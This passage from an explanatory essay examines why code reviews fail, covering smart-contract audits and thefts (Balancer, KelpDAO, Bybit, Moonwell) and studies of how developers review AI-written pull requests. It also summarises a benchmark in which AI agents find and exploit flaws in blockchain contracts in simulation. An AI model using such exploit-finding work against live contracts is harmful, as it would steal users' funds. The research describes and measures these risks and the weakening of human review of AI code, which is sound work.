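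The first correction was to match each audited protocol with a similar unaudited one. The link between audits and breaches was then no longer significant, for either the number of breaches or the money lost. But matching accounts only for characteristics that researchers can record, and they can't easily record how careful a team is.

For the second correction, Landsman and colleagues looked for an event that led some developers to buy audits without otherwise changing their risk. In August 2022 the FBI advised investors to check whether a protocol had had an independent code audit. The researchers expected this advice to have the most effect on protocols whose investors vote on how to run them. After the notice, the audit rate of those protocols rose by about 11 percentage points relative to others. If the notice affected breaches only by prompting audits, any resulting change in breaches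 would be due to the audits. They found no significant change in breaches.

These results don't show that audits are useless. Only about 200 protocols in the sample suffered a breach, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. "Audited" is also a loose category. Auditors need no license and follow no common standard, and their reports list problems by severity instead of giving a pass or fail. The study recorded only whether a protocol hired an auditor before launch, not whether the developers fixed the problems found or whether the audit covered the faulty code. Its tests also don't compare simple protocols with complex ones, so they don't show whether audits work less well for complex code.

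### Top-tier auditors and bug bounties

Landsman and colleagues next asked whether it mattered who did the audit. They counted an auditor as top-tier if it was among the three with the largest market share over the previous six months. Market share measures popularity, which may or may not reflect skill.

The estimated benefit of hiring a top-tier auditor depends on the statistical method. After a standard correction for how developers select audits, top-tier auditors did no better than others. Two other methods, which again relied on outside influences on developers' choices, linked top-tier audits to fewer breaches and smaller losses.

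One of those methods used the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Landsman and colleagues reasoned that teams with in-house programmers could now use AI to check their own code and would have less need for an expensive auditor. They counted a team as having in-house programmers if it had a public code repository on GitHub. After the release, those teams became 17 percentage points less likely to hire a top-tier auditor than other teams. The method assumes that ChatGPT affected breaches only through the choice of auditor, which is doubtful because a team that uses AI to write and check code may also end up with a different number of bugs.

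The other kind of review they studied is the *bug bounty*, a standing offer to pay any outsider who finds and reports a flaw, with more money for more serious flaws. Bounties mostly cover code already in use. Auditing firms carried out over 91% of the reviews before launch, while bounty hunters carried out 77% of those after it.

In a month-by-month comparison, protocols with a bounty had a breach rate about 0.4 percentage points lower than those without one, and they lost less money. Selection could bias this figure in either direction, because both risky protocols and sophisticated teams may be more likely to offer bounties. Landsman and colleagues therefore repeated the test using the release of ChatGPT, and again found that bounties reduced breaches.

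The ChatGPT-based estimates are too large to be believable. Taken as changes in probability, they imply that a bounty cuts the risk of a breach by 28 percentage points and a top-tier audit cuts it by 171, although only 4% of protocols suffer a breach in their first six months. The audit result also implies that teams with public code had relatively more breaches after ChatGPT appeared, because they bought fewer top-tier audits, while the bounty result implies that they had relatively fewer, because they offered more bounties. The tests cover different periods in a protocol's life, so both results could be true, but they are weak support for ranking one kind of review above another. In *Auditing decentralized finance (DeFi) protocols*, which gives an abstract of the research, Lyandres (2024), one of the team, more cautiously calls the evidence descriptive.

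If bounties do work better than ordinary audits, incentives are one possible reason. An auditing firm usually earns the same fee whatever it finds, while a bounty hunter is paid only for finding something. Reputation puts some pressure on auditors, but not for long. Landsman and colleagues found that an auditor lost about 4.2 percentage points of market share within three months of a breach at a protocol it had audited, but by six months they could no longer detect a significant loss.

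But a bounty also attracts more people, lasts longer than an audit of a few weeks, and can cover code that developers added after the audit. Its advantage could come from greater effort or wider scope as much as from better incentives. A lack of human understanding is a less likely explanation for the breaches that bounties prevent, since somebody found the flaw in each case.

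## Smart contracts that passed review and were then drained

Researchers can often tell whether an auditor had examined the code behind an individual loss, which Landsman and colleagues' records could not show. Smart contract code is usually public, so anyone can compare the version an auditor approved with the version thieves attacked. Many audit firms publish reports that list the files they examined. The losses appear on a public ledger, and researchers can measure how much an attacker could steal through a flaw by running the attack on a simulated copy of the blockchain.

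Payments on a blockchain are also hard to reverse. Moody's could keep a mistaken rating for a year and then lower it, but a smart contract can lose all its funds within minutes of a thief finding the flaw. Thieves can read the same code as the auditors without a deadline.

Most people who explain these losses have a stake in the explanation because they lost the money, reviewed the code or sell a service that might have helped. Outsiders can check their claims about dates and versions against the public code, but their claims about who was responsible call for more caution.

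### The DAO

In 2016, thousands of people put about $150 million worth of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, into an investment fund called The DAO. The fund was a smart contract, and its members voted on what to finance. Its developers had hired an outside firm to review the code. In June, an attacker withdrew about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than $50 million.

The flaw was a type called *reentrancy*, in which a program pays out money before updating its record of what it owes. Programmers had publicly described this type of flaw days earlier, and one of the fund's developers had announced that no money was at risk. This looks like a failure of effort, because people who already understood the problem had not looked for it everywhere. Most Ethereum users then agreed to alter the blockchain's record so investors could get their money back, a remedy that later victims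 have seldom had.

### Balancer and its repeated audits

Balancer is a protocol where people trade tokens against shared pools. Thieves attacked it on November 3, 2025, and Balancer's post-mortem put the theft at $121.1 million. The project and outside rescuers protected or recovered $45.7 million of that, according to AMBCrypto's *Balancer recovers $45.7M after $121M hack*.

The flaw was a rounding error. When a trader asked for an exact amount of a token, the program rounded that amount down before calculating the price, and so charged slightly too little. Rounding matters more when the number is small. Dropping the cents takes less than 0.1% off a bill of $1,000.90 but almost half off a bill of $1.90. The thieves found conditions in which the error was large enough to profit from.

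Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), of the audit firm OpenZeppelin, traced the error's history. The rounding was harmless in the original pools. A programmer had left a comment in the code warning that a rounding error would occur only if someone replaced a particular function. Developers replaced it first in July 2021 and then, in September, in the type of pool that the thieves mainly attacked.

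Four independent firms reviewed parts of this version of Balancer. Two of the others have also published accounts of the hack: Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) and Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025).

| Review | What the firm examined | The rounding flaw |
|---|---|---|
| OpenZeppelin, February–March 2021 | The original pools and the central vault | Harmless in those pools |
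| Trail of Bits, April 2021 | An early version of the code | Absent, though the firm found similar ones |
| OpenZeppelin, August–September 2021 | Changes to the existing stable pools | In other pools, outside the audit |
| Trail of Bits, October 2021 | Another new type, linear pools | Found, with "undetermined severity" |
| Certora, June–September 2022 | The pools that thieves later attacked | Not covered by the properties it proved |
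| Trail of Bits, September 2022 | The same pools, without their mathematics library | In the excluded library |

OpenZeppelin's part in this was a scope failure. The pools it approved were safe, but developers added unsafe ones during and after its second audit. A user who knew only that Balancer had passed repeated audits could easily have assumed that someone had checked all of it.

The October 2021 review came closer to a comprehension failure. The Trail of Bits reviewers saw the faulty rounding but could not determine whether anyone could exploit it in the linear pools. They warned Balancer about it anyway and recommended extensive *fuzzing*, in which a program tries huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any breaks a rule. Trail of Bits says that in 2021 the industry did not regard rounding as a serious risk, which may be why the unresolved finding did not delay the project.

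Certora went further than an ordinary audit and used software to prove that the shares users held never added up to more than the recorded total, and that nobody could create new shares without adding assets to the pool. Both statements were true, but neither ruled out a trader gaining a little on each trade. Certora's 2022 report, *Stable Pool*, described the code as correct "with respect to the formal rules" that the two teams had written. Anyone who took this as approval of the pools in general made the same mistake as with the OpenZeppelin audits, except that here the list of rules was incomplete, not the list of files.

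Certora later identified two rules that would have caught the error. One is that a trader who swaps one token for another and then swaps back should never end up with more than they started with. Someone with no programming experience can understand that rule, so part of the difficulty was thinking of it. Even with the right rule, the 2022 proof might have missed the flaw, because Certora had simplified the pool's mathematics to make the proofs manageable, and such simplifications can hide small rounding errors.

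The flaw remained in public code for more than four years despite a bug bounty, which suggests that it was hard to find. After thieves exploited it, Certora identified the cause in two and a quarter hours. This supports Christiano's claim that confirming a security flaw is much easier than finding one.

### KelpDAO's single verifier

KelpDAO issues rsETH, a token that represents ether its users have deposited. It used a *bridge* to let people use rsETH on other blockchains, in which a contract on Ethereum locks up tokens and releases them when a message from another blockchain authorizes the release. The contract can't read data on the other blockchain, so it depends on outside services, called verifiers, to confirm that each message is genuine.

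KelpDAO's bridge required confirmation from only one verifier. On April 18, 2026, an attacker who had compromised that verifier got the contract to release 116,500 rsETH, worth $292 million, in a single transaction. Runtime Verification's *KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway* (2026) emphasizes that the contract worked exactly as its developers designed it. KelpDAO had paid for an audit of its smart contracts, but the audit did not cover settings such as the number of verifiers.

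This is the clearest scope failure among these cases. The reviewers approved sound code, but the danger was in a part of the system that nobody had asked them to examine. It would not have been hard to understand, since the setting was just the number one. The contract held $1.07 billion. As at the rating agencies, neither of the two jobs involved covered the problem.

Runtime Verification recommends formal modeling, a service it sells, in which developers list everyone and everything that a system trusts and work out what would happen if each failed. This would probably have exposed the reliance on a single verifier, but a one-page checklist might have too, and both methods depend on somebody remembering to include the verifiers. A second verifier would have helped only if the attacker could not have compromised both in the same way.

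### Bybit's three signatures

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, lost about $1.5 billion on February 21, 2025, in the largest cryptocurrency theft at the time. It kept the money in a *cold wallet*, a long-term storage account meant to be harder to reach than those used for daily business. The chief executive, Ben Zhou, and two other executives had to approve what appeared to be a routine transfer, according to Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a reprinted *New York Times* report.

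They approved a single transaction. The wallet was a smart contract made by a company called Safe, and it worked properly. The Safe Ecosystem Foundation said that the attackers had compromised the computer of a developer who worked on the wallet, and that outside investigators had found no vulnerability in Safe's contracts or source code.

The signers could check the transaction in two places. Safe's web page showed the transfer they expected, because the attackers had altered the page. Each signer's *hardware wallet*, a small device that holds their signing key, received the real request, which gave the attackers control of the whole account. Zhou signed last. The security firm CertiK reports that he later said he had checked the web page but had not verified the data on his device.

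Checking the device may not have helped him. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, compared the real and false requests as a typical wallet would display them. Much of each was a string of characters that no person could read, and the two were easy to confuse. The false request specified a different type of operation, but Bybit had intentionally approved one of that type in January. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) also concludes that the signers could not see what they were signing, because the page was false and hardware wallets do not display the full meaning of a request.

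On that evidence, the executives' approval was a comprehension failure, because studying the device for longer would not have shown them what the transaction would do. But the request was understandable with the right tools. Trail of Bits recommends running a separate program on a clean computer to work out what a transaction should look like, then comparing the result with the device character by character, which would take minutes. Bybit also had reason to take precautions, because thieves had deceived signers at WazirX and Radiant Capital during the previous year and taken about $280 million in total. The company therefore made too little effort to give its signers something they could understand. Zhou told the *Times* that he should have paid more attention to this area.

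The three signatures protected Bybit against one careless or dishonest executive, but all three executives relied on the same web page. Bybit said in a press release that the attackers had been able to "totally deceive signers". That is true of signers who trusted the page, but it also puts the blame on Safe.

The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* suggests letting employees preview a transaction's result before they sign, and delaying large withdrawals. A preview may fail for the same reason the web page did. CertiK notes that simulated transactions also looked normal in the Radiant theft. A delay gives other people time to notice a strange request, even if the signer doesn't understand the transaction.

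### Moonwell's missing multiplication

Moonwell is a lending protocol where borrowers deposit one asset as collateral and borrow another. An oracle supplies the collateral's price. If the collateral's value falls too low compared with the debt, anyone may *liquidate* the loan by repaying some of the debt and taking collateral in exchange at the oracle's price. Bots constantly watch for such loans.

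Moonwell accepted cbETH, a Coinbase token worth about 1.12 ether in February 2026. To find its price in dollars, the protocol had to multiply 1.12 by the dollar price of ether, which gave roughly $2,200. That month a programmer on the project changed how Moonwell received prices in several of its markets. The change left out the multiplication, so the oracle returned a price of $1.12. Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude* quotes Moonwell's post-mortem, which gives this as the cause.

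Rekt's *Moonwell*, by an anonymous author, describes how the change was approved. The record of the change named Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic AI model, as a co-author. GitHub's AI reviewer, Copilot, examined all four changed files and left four comments. Human reviewers then approved the pull request. Finally, the people who govern the protocol voted on the change, with 99.1% of votes in favor.

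The new price took effect at 6:01 p.m. UTC on February 15. Bots began liquidating loans in the same block (a batch of transactions that a blockchain records together). They could repay about a dollar of debt and take a cbETH token worth $2,200. Within four minutes, Moonwell's risk manager noticed the problem and stopped almost all new borrowing of cbETH. It could not stop the liquidations, because correcting the oracle required a vote and a waiting period that together lasted five days. The bots took 1,096 cbETH. A smaller group of users borrowed cbETH at the false price against very little collateral.

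Moonwell was left with about $1.78 million of *bad debt*, loans that were unlikely to be repaid. About 181 of the borrowers whose collateral disappeared also lost a net total of $2.68 million, according to a recovery proposal reported by The Cryptonomist (2026). Adding the two figures would be wrong because these borrowers still had what they had borrowed.

The reviewers could have found this error without any difficult reasoning by running the new code and comparing the price it gave with the one on any cryptocurrency exchange. This was a failure of effort, since a few more minutes of the right kind of checking would have led a competent reviewer to reject the code.

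The mistake would have been less obvious to someone who read only the changed lines. The exchange rate between cbETH and ether is a valid number, and the code looks wrong only to a reader who checks whether that number is in dollars. This probably explains how several reviewers could miss such a simple mistake. It is a reason to run the code, but it doesn't show that the code was too hard to understand.

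Mikko Ohtamaa, of the firm Trading Strategy, argued that an automated test should have caught the error regardless of who wrote the code. Moonwell had tests, but none of them checked whether a price was plausible. One of the edits that Rekt attributes to Claude added a check that the price was above zero, which a price of $1.12 passes.

Moonwell had lost $1.7 million through a pricing problem in October 2025. In November, after the Balancer theft disturbed the market, its oracle gave one token an implausible value of about 1.65 million ether, and the protocol was left with $3.7 million of bad debt. By February, a rule rejecting any sudden price change of 99% would have been an obvious precaution.

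Unlike the programmers, most of the voters presumably could not read the code, and they were voting on what looked like a routine upgrade that others had already checked. Like the Australian councils, they relied on an expert approval that they could not assess. If three reviewers work independently and each catch 80% of such errors, only 0.8% get through, but if the second and third trust the first, 20% get through, however many people vote.

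Public discussion focused on whether the AI model was to blame. Pashov, the security auditor who drew attention to Claude's name, at first attributed the vulnerability to the model. According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*, he later softened this, saying that even a senior developer could have made the same mistake, and criticized the project's testing instead.

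The published evidence doesn't establish that Claude wrote the faulty part. Rekt concludes that the AI made the error, but the edits it lists as Claude's don't include the choice of price source. Ohtamaa later gave the pull request to Claude and asked which oracle address was incorrect and why. The model could tell from the question that there was an error and roughly where to look, so the exercise shows little about what an ordinary AI review would have found.

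AI could have contributed less directly. Patrick Collins, of the audit firm Cyfrin, warned that AI is good at convincing programmers that their code is good, and reviewers may well read tidy code more quickly. Protos also reports that the programmer's public profile showed more than 1,000 saved changes in the previous week, or about one every 2.4 minutes in a 40-hour week. Hurried reviews are likely at that pace, but nobody has published how long the reviewers spent on this change or whether they would have read a human's work more carefully.

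### Thefts that reviews prevented

When an audit prevents a theft, there is no loss to investigate and usually no news story, so a reader who knows Balancer only from its 2025 theft would conclude that its auditors achieved very little. Trail of Bits spent six weeks reviewing Balancer's next version and published its report in December 2024. *Balancer v3* (2024) lists 21 problems, including three that could have let somebody empty the vault that holds the pools' money. The 2025 theft did not affect that version.

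In defending the industry, Brener and colleagues point out that OpenZeppelin's audits found more than 700 critical or high-severity flaws before launch, by the company's own count. Thieves might never have found some of those flaws, but if even one in twenty would have led to a theft, the audits prevented 35 thefts. That is compatible with Landsman and colleagues' finding of no detectable average effect.

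Famous thefts are also a poor guide to how often each kind of failure occurs. They are famous for the amount stolen, which has little to do with how the reviewers went wrong.

### The falling cost of searching for flaws

AI systems have made it much cheaper to search code already in use for flaws. Xiao, Killian and colleagues built a test, SCONE-bench, from 405 contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. They gave AI agents up to an hour to find and exploit the flaw in each contract, using simulated blockchains so that no real money was at risk. Between them, ten models succeeded on 207 of the contracts, or 51%. Because the models might have learned about some of these thefts in training, the researchers also looked separately at the 34 contracts exploited after the models' training data ended. Between them, three models succeeded on 19 of these.

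Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 then searched 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. Each model found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. GPT-5's search cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, so an attacker would barely have made a profit. Four days after the models found one of the flaws, a thief independently used it to take about $1,000.

Those tests took place in October 2025, and the cost was already falling quickly. Across four generations of Claude models, the typical amount of text a model had to process per successful attack fell by 70%. Obscure contracts that were once hardly worth a skilled thief's time are therefore becoming worth searching.

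Xiao and colleagues also checked whether thieves took more money from contracts with more complicated code. None of their measures of complexity correlated meaningfully with the amount taken. That amount depended mainly on how much money the contract held, so a large loss is not evidence that the flaw was hard to understand.

Developers can run the same kind of search before launch for a few dollars, but a search that finds nothing is only modest evidence that a contract is safe, because the ten models together failed on almost half of the benchmark's contracts. The benchmark also excludes thefts that relied on stolen keys or deceiving people, so success on it is no evidence that an AI reviewer would have protected Bybit.

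## How developers review AI-written code in practice

GitHub has public review records for millions of changes, including the one that broke Moonwell's price feed. The records show who approved a change, who commented and how long it waited, but not whether anyone read the code, because a reviewer who studies a change for an hour and approves it without comment leaves the same record as one who approves it at a glance. Researchers have also asked reviewers what they do, though people may describe themselves as more careful than they are.

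Much of this research uses one dataset, AIDev, which covers pull requests by five coding agents (OpenAI's Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) up to the end of July 2025. Today's agents are far more capable, so the dataset's evidence on code quality is out of date, though its evidence on how reviewers behave may be less so.

### Changes that no human reviewed

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, 23% were reviewed only by AI tools, and 16% were reviewed with people visibly taking part.

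Reviewers left about as few traces on human-written code as on AI-written code. In repositories with both kinds of change, people visibly took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' changes and 30.8% of the human-written ones. The overall figure depends heavily on one agent. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) found review records for 51.2% of Copilot's pull requests but only 5.4% of Codex's, and Codex had opened about two-thirds of the total.

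Human review of agents' code in public repositories has recently become much more common. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examines the histories of 2,860 such repositories up to February 2026. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged changes had no human review. By February 2026 the share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the steady rate of about 14% for human-written changes. Developers also seemed to choose which changes to review. In projects that merged some changes unreviewed, 69% of the agents' changes to tests had no review, compared with 25% of their bug fixes.

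The table gives Agarwal and colleagues' figures for who took part in reviews. These are averages across projects for the whole period, including the early months when most agent changes had no review.

| People who took part in the review | Agents' changes | Human-written changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who ran the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
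| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

By these figures, agents' changes get either less or more independent review than human-written ones, depending on who counts as the author. If the author is the developer who ran the agent, somebody independent looked at 25% of the agents' changes, compared with 48% of the human-written ones. Counting the agent as the author makes that developer an independent reviewer and raises the first figure to 66%. The developer who asked for the code knows best what it was supposed to do, but will probably forget to check for anything they forgot to ask for, so they are a weak substitute for a colleague.

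### Reviewers who approve more over time

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) investigated whether individual reviewers become more lenient as they see more AI-written code. They compared each person's earlier reviews with their later ones, using 11,429 reviews made over seven months by 400 people who had each reviewed agents' pull requests at least ten times.

These reviewers approved the change in 27.9% of the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% of the last tenth. The rise was smaller between the first and second halves, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Over time, 52% of the reviewers became more approving and 28% became less so. Inline comments, which reviewers attach to particular lines of code, fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The typical wait for a review grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5.

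In the same repositories, the approval rate for human-written changes fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient about everything. By June, they were approving agents' changes about 10 percentage points more often. However, this comparison uses monthly totals and does not follow the same reviewers over time. Developers may also have started giving easy jobs to agents, leaving harder changes to humans.

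Yu and colleagues discuss three explanations:

- **Earned trust.** Reviewers learned from experience that the agents' code was usually good, and reasonably relaxed.
- **Workload.** Reviewers had growing backlogs, which would explain the longer waits, and ended up clearing them by approving.
- **Habit.** After many uneventful reviews, reviewers began to approve without looking closely.

The first explanation involves no failure if the trust was deserved. The other two would involve failures of effort, since these reviewers could presumably have understood the code.

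Yu and colleagues think habit explains the rise in approval better than trust in the agents does, because reviewers who became more approving also commented less. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than 10 points left 0.48 fewer comments per review than before, while those with stable approval rates commented about as much. The researchers argue that reviewers who had merely come to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as closely.

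But the number of comments is a poor measure of how closely someone inspected the code. Reviewers often comment because they object to something, so better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments. Some comments aren't criticism. In the repositories with both kinds of change, Duma and colleagues found that 26% of human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI tool, such as to fix a failing test.

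Choosing between the explanations requires knowing whether the agents' code improved, which Yu and colleagues did not measure. Improvement is plausible, since the agents received updates during 2025. The typical change stayed about the same size, but size is a poor measure of quality. Yu and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from the effect of the date, and found that experience mattered more. But each reviewer gains experience as time passes, and half of the reviewers had no more than about 17 reviews, so the separation is rough.

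### What happened after merging

If reviewers were approving a lot of bad code, developers should later have had to undo more of it. Kraishan followed 26,283 merged changes for 90 days and checked whether anyone reversed work in the file that each change altered most.

| Author of the change | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|
| Codex | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 11.4% |
| Humans | 11.5% |
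| Copilot | 12.5% |
| Devin | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differed from humans by more than chance could easily explain. Kraishan also searched the added code for text patterns that often indicate a security problem, such as a password written into a program. These appeared in 2.9% of the agents' changes and 4.6% of the human-written ones.

Reviewers seem to have paid more attention to Devin, the agent with the worse record, than to Codex. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compares merged changes by agents with human-written ones from the same repositories and periods. Codex's changes drew fewer comments than the human-written ones, and Devin's drew more. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, inspected 364 merged agent changes by hand. People had visibly asked for revisions or edited the code themselves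 in 25 of Devin's 107 changes, but in only one of Codex's 167. This fits the idea that reviewers check an agent less closely once it has earned their trust, although developers may also have given Codex simpler tasks that needed less discussion.

Kraishan's revert rates are only a rough measure of quality. His method may count the reversal of some other change to the same file, and it misses faults that developers fixed without reverting the change. Most of the agents' changes also came from repositories that had no human-written changes in his sample. He grouped the results by agent rather than by month, so they can't show whether the code improved while Yu and colleagues' reviewers were becoming more lenient.

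A change can also contain faults nobody has noticed. In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) ran an automated quality checker on the code before and after 1,210 merged bug fixes by AI agents. Most of the new problems made the code harder to maintain. Actual bugs were less common but often severe. They concluded that a successful merge is not a reliable sign of good code.

### What reviewers say they do

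*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 239 practitioners from 31 countries, who answered matching questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. More than three-quarters had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. A companion paper, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), reports other answers from the same people, so the two papers count as one survey.

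| Respondents who reported | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust in the code | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Approving mainly because tests cover the risky behavior | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approving mainly because they can reason through every critical case | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Blocking a change if they can't verify part of it in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Approving such a change and noting the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
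| Willingness to accept a rewrite meant to leave behavior unchanged, without further explanation, if it passes automated tests | 52.3% | 19.7% |

Judging by these answers, reviewers are much stricter with AI-written code. They trust its tests less, partly because an agent may have written the tests too, and they rely more on working through the logic themselves. They also said they give higher priority to running the code, the check that would have exposed Moonwell's pricing error.

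The companion paper is about who does the extra work. Since AI-written pull requests became common, 78% of respondents had seen more pull requests needing review. An agent makes a change easy to produce, but somebody still has to explain it, test it and take responsibility for it. If the submitter skips this work, the reviewer has to do it, and Rahman and colleagues call the transferred work *reviewability debt*. One respondent called it unfair when a change "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour".

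About 65% of the reviewers said they were more likely to postpone or skip a pull request with a vague, AI-generated description, and 51% said the same of a very large one that the submitter had not split up. Two-thirds wanted automated tests to pass before they started reviewing. Few objected to code simply because AI wrote it, and only 13% said they now review AI-written code last.

All of this is self-reported. In the question about accepting changes without further explanation, respondents always rated human-written changes before AI-written ones, which may have encouraged them to exaggerate the contrast. Rahman and colleagues treat the differences between the two ratings as upper limits. They recruited respondents through public email addresses and LinkedIn, and people with strong feelings about AI-written code were probably more likely to answer.

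Agarwal and colleagues studied what developers write in public. They collected 38,709 articles and Reddit threads, filtered them for relevance, and drew a random sample of 3,100. A language model labeled the claims in these documents and attached a quotation to each label. The researchers used the labels to build a diagram of 67 relationships, most of them claims that one thing increases or decreases another. Many of the writers said that heavy workloads make reviewers skim code and that tidy code makes them less wary.

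The sample shows what people argue about, not how often each thing happens. It includes marketing by companies that sell AI tools, and AI may have written some of the text. Agarwal and colleagues present the diagram as a set of hypotheses for others to test.

### Code without an author's intent

Many of these writers also claim that reviewers of AI-written code have no human author's intent to check it against. Suppose a shop wants to discount large orders, and a new program discounts orders of $100 or more. A reviewer can see what the program does without knowing whether an order of exactly $100 should qualify. A human programmer could say whether they meant to include it, but an agent may have included it arbitrarily, and the person who asked for the program may never have considered the question.

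Agarwal and colleagues divide the claimed harm into three parts. Review takes longer because the reviewer has to reconstruct what the code is for. Reviewers catch fewer mistakes, even when they try hard, because they have nothing to compare the code with. They also put in less effort because the work is discouraging.

Survey respondents made similar complaints. Of the 158 who said AI-written changes were harder to approve, 30% mentioned unclear intent or doubted that the submitter understood the code, and 41% mentioned project knowledge that the AI lacked. When they can't follow difficult logic, 71% ask a human author to clarify it, but only 50% ask the person who prompted an AI. Presumably some expect that person not to know.

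Losing the author's intent is different from failing to understand the code. The reviewer in the shop example understands how the program behaves but lacks a specification. More time with the code won't supply one, but a short conversation with whoever runs the shop might.

The claim is too strong if taken literally. Somebody asked the agent for the change, and that request is often on record. Human authors also write vague descriptions, forget their reasons and change jobs. The loss mainly affects the many small decisions that the request did not cover and that a human programmer would have had to make personally. A team can recover some of what is lost by requiring the person who ran the agent to understand and explain the result. Respondents seem to value that understanding, since 57.5% said the prompter's expertise affected their initial trust in a change, compared with 32.3% for the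 AI tool's reputation.

### Stated caution and recorded behavior

Some records are consistent with reviewers' claims that they review AI-written changes more strictly than human-written ones. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that in five repositories, someone other than the author approved 35% of the agents' pull requests and 53% of the human-written ones. In one of them, crewAI, developers merged a deletion submitted by a human, but the same deletion stalled when a bot account submitted it.

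Other findings don't match the survey's. Agarwal and colleagues found that developers merge agents' changes several times faster than human-written ones. Half of the agents' changes received no comments, compared with 38% of the human-written ones. Yu and colleagues found that the reviewers they followed became more lenient over time.

Some of this conflict probably comes from comparing different situations. Survey respondents asked about an AI-written pull request may picture a stranger's submission, but often the only person who examines an agent's change is the developer who ran the agent. Developers could easily be stricter with other people's AI-written code than with their own.

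Reviewers may also start out cautious and relax later. In January 2025, reviewers in Yu and colleagues' data approved agents' changes less often than human-written ones, which matches the distrust in the survey. By June they approved agents' changes more often. Survey respondents who had reviewed more AI-written changes reported a slightly smaller gap in trust, but the link was too weak for a firm conclusion.

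The falling share of unreviewed changes that Agarwal and colleagues report is compatible with what Yu and colleagues found, though Agarwal and colleagues see the two results as opposites. Yu and colleagues looked only at changes that somebody had reviewed, and their data stop in July 2025, when the share of unreviewed changes was still high. A project can start reviewing nearly all of its agents' changes while its reviewers look less closely at each one.

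### Senior sign-off and code that nobody reads

In March 2026, reports appeared that Amazon had made senior engineers responsible for checking AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* cites an internal email and a briefing obtained by the *Financial Times*. The briefing linked a "trend of incidents" to such changes and said they had a "high blast radius", meaning the incidents did widespread damage.

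Amazon disputed this, as Fortune (2026) and Tech Brew (2026) reported. It told Fortune that junior and mid-level engineers did not need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes, that only one of the incidents discussed was related to AI, and that none involved AI-written code. This prominent example of compulsory senior sign-off may therefore never have existed as reported.

There are reasonable arguments for such a rule. A senior engineer is more likely to know how a change could affect other systems, and a named person who will be blamed for mistakes has a reason to read carefully. Some of the writers in Agarwal and colleagues' sample say that reviews improve when a team refuses to accept "the AI did it" as an excuse.

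The main argument against requiring senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes is that they have limited time. At a company where AI helps with most changes, a rule covering all of them would send senior engineers nearly everything, putting them under the pressure that encourages habitual approval. A narrower rule would avoid some of this. Several of the survey's respondents wanted an expert in the relevant part of the system to approve risky changes, such as changes to access permissions. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having someone recheck long runs of approvals by the same person.

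Many open-source projects require only that a human be involved in AI-written contributions. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories. Most of the policies allowed AI-written contributions, and 74% required some human involvement.

StrongDM, a company that makes security software, has a team in which humans must not write or review code. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, by the company's chief technology officer (McCarthy, 2026), describes how people write specifications and scenarios for the software and correct the system as a whole, while agents keep revising the code and running checks on it until the results are satisfactory. Willison (2026), a software developer who saw a demonstration before the announcement, compares this to a "dark factory", where robots can work without lights because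 nobody needs to see.

This approach has two advantages over asking people to skim thousands of changes. The team has to write down its intent before the code exists, which addresses part of the problem of lost intent, and agents can repeat the same checks after every revision. However, McCarthy suggests that a team should spend at least $1,000 a day on AI usage for each human engineer.

Other developers were not yet treating AI review as a replacement for human review, at least on GitHub. Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) examined 3,109 pull requests in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*. Developers merged 68% of those reviewed only by humans, but 45% of those reviewed only by AI tools. The researchers attribute the lower rate to the AI tools' noisy, unhelpful comments, although people may also have chosen to review changes they already wanted.

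Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) raises a different objection, that StrongDM's rules overturn the usual way of assigning responsibility for what software does and that regulators are not prepared for this. A named person can still sign the specification, but it can be incomplete, as Certora's was for Balancer.

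## Experiments on people and AI systems checking AI-written work

Experimenters know which flaws are in the work they give reviewers, so they can measure two rates that can't be calculated from repository records. The *detection rate* is the share of known flaws that a reviewer finds. The *false approval rate* is the share of flawed artifacts that the reviewer approves.

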